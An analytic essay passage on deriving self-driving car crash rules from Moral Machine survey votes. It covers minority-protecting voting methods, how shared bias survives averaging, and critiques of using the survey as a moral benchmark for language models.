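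Paulo and colleagues worry about votes in which a majority targets a particular minority, such as a population that is 70% elderly deciding whether cars should spare the old or the young. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes voting methods that would protect the younger 30%. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. Under one method, a group with a share s of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all of them prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the options to it. If there were ten crash policies, the younger 30% could block "always spare the older person" by agreeing that it is unacceptable and that at least eight of the others are better.

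By itself, this method can let through policies that few people support. When Dong and colleagues tried it on Moral Machine data, it accepted at least one option without majority approval in all 60 trials. A variant that gives groups more power against unpopular options avoided the problem. The trials used the estimated preferences of 137 people, but the researchers generated the approvals by computer without asking the participants, so the results compare voting methods and don't show which crash policies people would reject. A real vote should ask objectors for their reasons, because a group could veto a fair policy out of prejudice.

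### Supplying the rule

Answers need to be most considered when they become the rule, since no official or debate then stands between a respondent's mistake and the car. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system of this kind from the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine users. From each person's choices, they estimated how much weight that person gave to 23 features of a crash, such as the number of girls involved and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They then averaged the N lists of weights:

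β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

In an emergency, the car would score each possible outcome as β̄·x, where x is the outcome's features, and choose the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this only for crashes in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not specify what to do.

The system made the same choice as a simulated vote among the individual users' models in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases with two outcomes each. This is a good result for the averaging step, but it does not show that the models describe the users well. Each user had made only about 14 choices, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that users may have been badly informed or spent too little time thinking, but they believe that much of the resulting noise cancels out.

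They are right about random error, but not about a bias that everyone shares. Suppose that a person's answer to a dilemma depends on the sum

v + b + e,

where v is the priority that the person would hold on reflection, b is a shared bias, and e is a random error that averages zero. If the sum is positive, the person spares the first party. For simplicity, let v be the same for everyone and let the random errors have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The average over N people is then v + b, with a margin of error of about 4/√N. Here are two invented dilemmas:

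| Dilemma | v | b | Answers for the first party | Average of 100 people | Average of 1.3 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pedestrians or one | 1 | 0 | 69% | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 1.000 ± 0.004 |
| An executive or a homeless person | 0 | 0.3 | 56% | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.300 ± 0.004 |

In the first dilemma, 31% of the answers go against the person's own priority, but the average still reflects that priority. In the second, everybody would treat the two people alike on reflection, so a preference for either one in the answers is a bias. A survey of 100 people would be too small to distinguish this bias from chance. A survey of 1.3 million would measure it very precisely, and it would look like a firm public preference. The voting system would then magnify it. Because the car always picks the option with the higher score, a bias that leads 56% of the answers to favor one side would settle every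 crash in which the victims are otherwise alike.

The Moral Machine's format may have had this sort of effect, because even users who wanted cars to ignore sex had to choose between sparing men and sparing women. Surveying more people would not have solved that problem. Researchers can average out some biases by giving different people different wordings, but only if they know about those biases. Even then, the midpoint between two slanted wordings is not necessarily neutral.

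Averaging can also underrepresent minorities, even when everyone answers honestly and without bias. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed a population of two groups whose members agree among themselves. They found that the minority prevails in less than its proportional share of disputed cases, and that the shortfall grows as the groups' values diverge. Their geometric analysis implies that a minority of 30% would prevail in about 26% of disputes if the groups disagreed about half of all cases, and in about 13% if they disagreed about five cases in six. If the groups misreport their weights to pull the average towards their own values, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome.

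Averaging is not unusually harsh on such a minority, which would lose every dispute under an ordinary majority vote on each crash. Feffer and colleagues also discuss picking one voter at random and following that person's weights. The 30% would then win 30% of the disputes, and nobody would gain by lying, but whether a pedestrian lived could depend on which voter the computer had picked.

A smaller project from December 2025 shows that such rules are far from usable. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues turned the choices of 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students, into a function that a car could maximise. Participants compared pairs of written scenarios that differed in features such as physical harm, the victim's responsibility and whether the car broke the law. The function correctly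 predicted 63.8% of the choices between two actions, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement between participants was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and some said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

The weights themselves give reason for caution. In the full model for serious crashes, a minor traffic violation, such as briefly entering a bus lane, counted more heavily against an action (−1.71) than speeding by 10 to 20 kilometres an hour in a residential area (−1.24). The difference is probably noise, but a car that followed these weights literally would choose speeding over the minor violation. The function also gives weight to the victim's age, which rule 9 forbids. Its most important part, the rule that minor harm is always chosen over severe harm, is based on a pilot study. No participant in the main experiment had to compare the two, because the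 researchers kept them in separate scenarios.

Gros and colleagues propose continually updating the function as society gives feedback. Updates would help if people's values changed or a larger sample improved the estimates, but a shared bias would return each time if the questions stayed the same.

Learning rules from votes seems to work better when voters know the subject. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible destinations for donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These voters see where the food goes, but hardly anyone has comparable experience of fatal crashes.

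### A yardstick for language models

Researchers now also use the Moral Machine to assess large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 crash dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations and calculated nine AMCEs for each. The score was the distance between the model's AMCEs (mᵢ) and those of the human users (hᵢ):

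D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

Larger models tended to be closer to the human averages, and a tenfold increase in size cut the distance by about 21%. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* that three older models changed their answers when told to adopt a persona. Political personas had an especially strong effect. For instance, GPT-4o normally favoured people of higher status, but favoured people of lower status when it answered as a progressive. Among human users, progressives and conservatives gave similar answers. A model's distance from the human averages may therefore depend a good deal on its instructions.

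LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using the Moral Machine as a benchmark, because the survey data then stand in for moral facts. He argues that philosophers use dilemmas to find out why people's intuitions differ between cases, and that a dilemma has no right answer by design. The second claim is too strong, since some of the Moral Machine's cases are easy, and Philippa Foot thought it was clear that the tram driver should steer towards the one man. But the main objection does not depend on that claim, because the average response may be wrong even where there is a right answer.

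Someone who denies that moral facts exist could reply that agreement with the public is the best standard available. LaCroix grants this but calls it irrelevant, since researchers often present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. Takemoto, for example, describes larger models as having "more reliable moral judgment", but also states that the human averages come mostly from Western countries and are not a universal moral standard.

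A simple calculation shows how much the distinction matters. Imagine a model that matches the human averages exactly on five attributes but ignores age, sex, fitness and social status. Its distance from the human users would be

√(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²) = 0.63.

Kim and colleagues measured a distance of 0.85 for GPT-4o without a persona. The hypothetical model's distance would be about three-quarters of that, solely because it ignores the personal characteristics that European rules forbid cars to consider. Its developer could improve the score by training it to prefer executives to homeless people.
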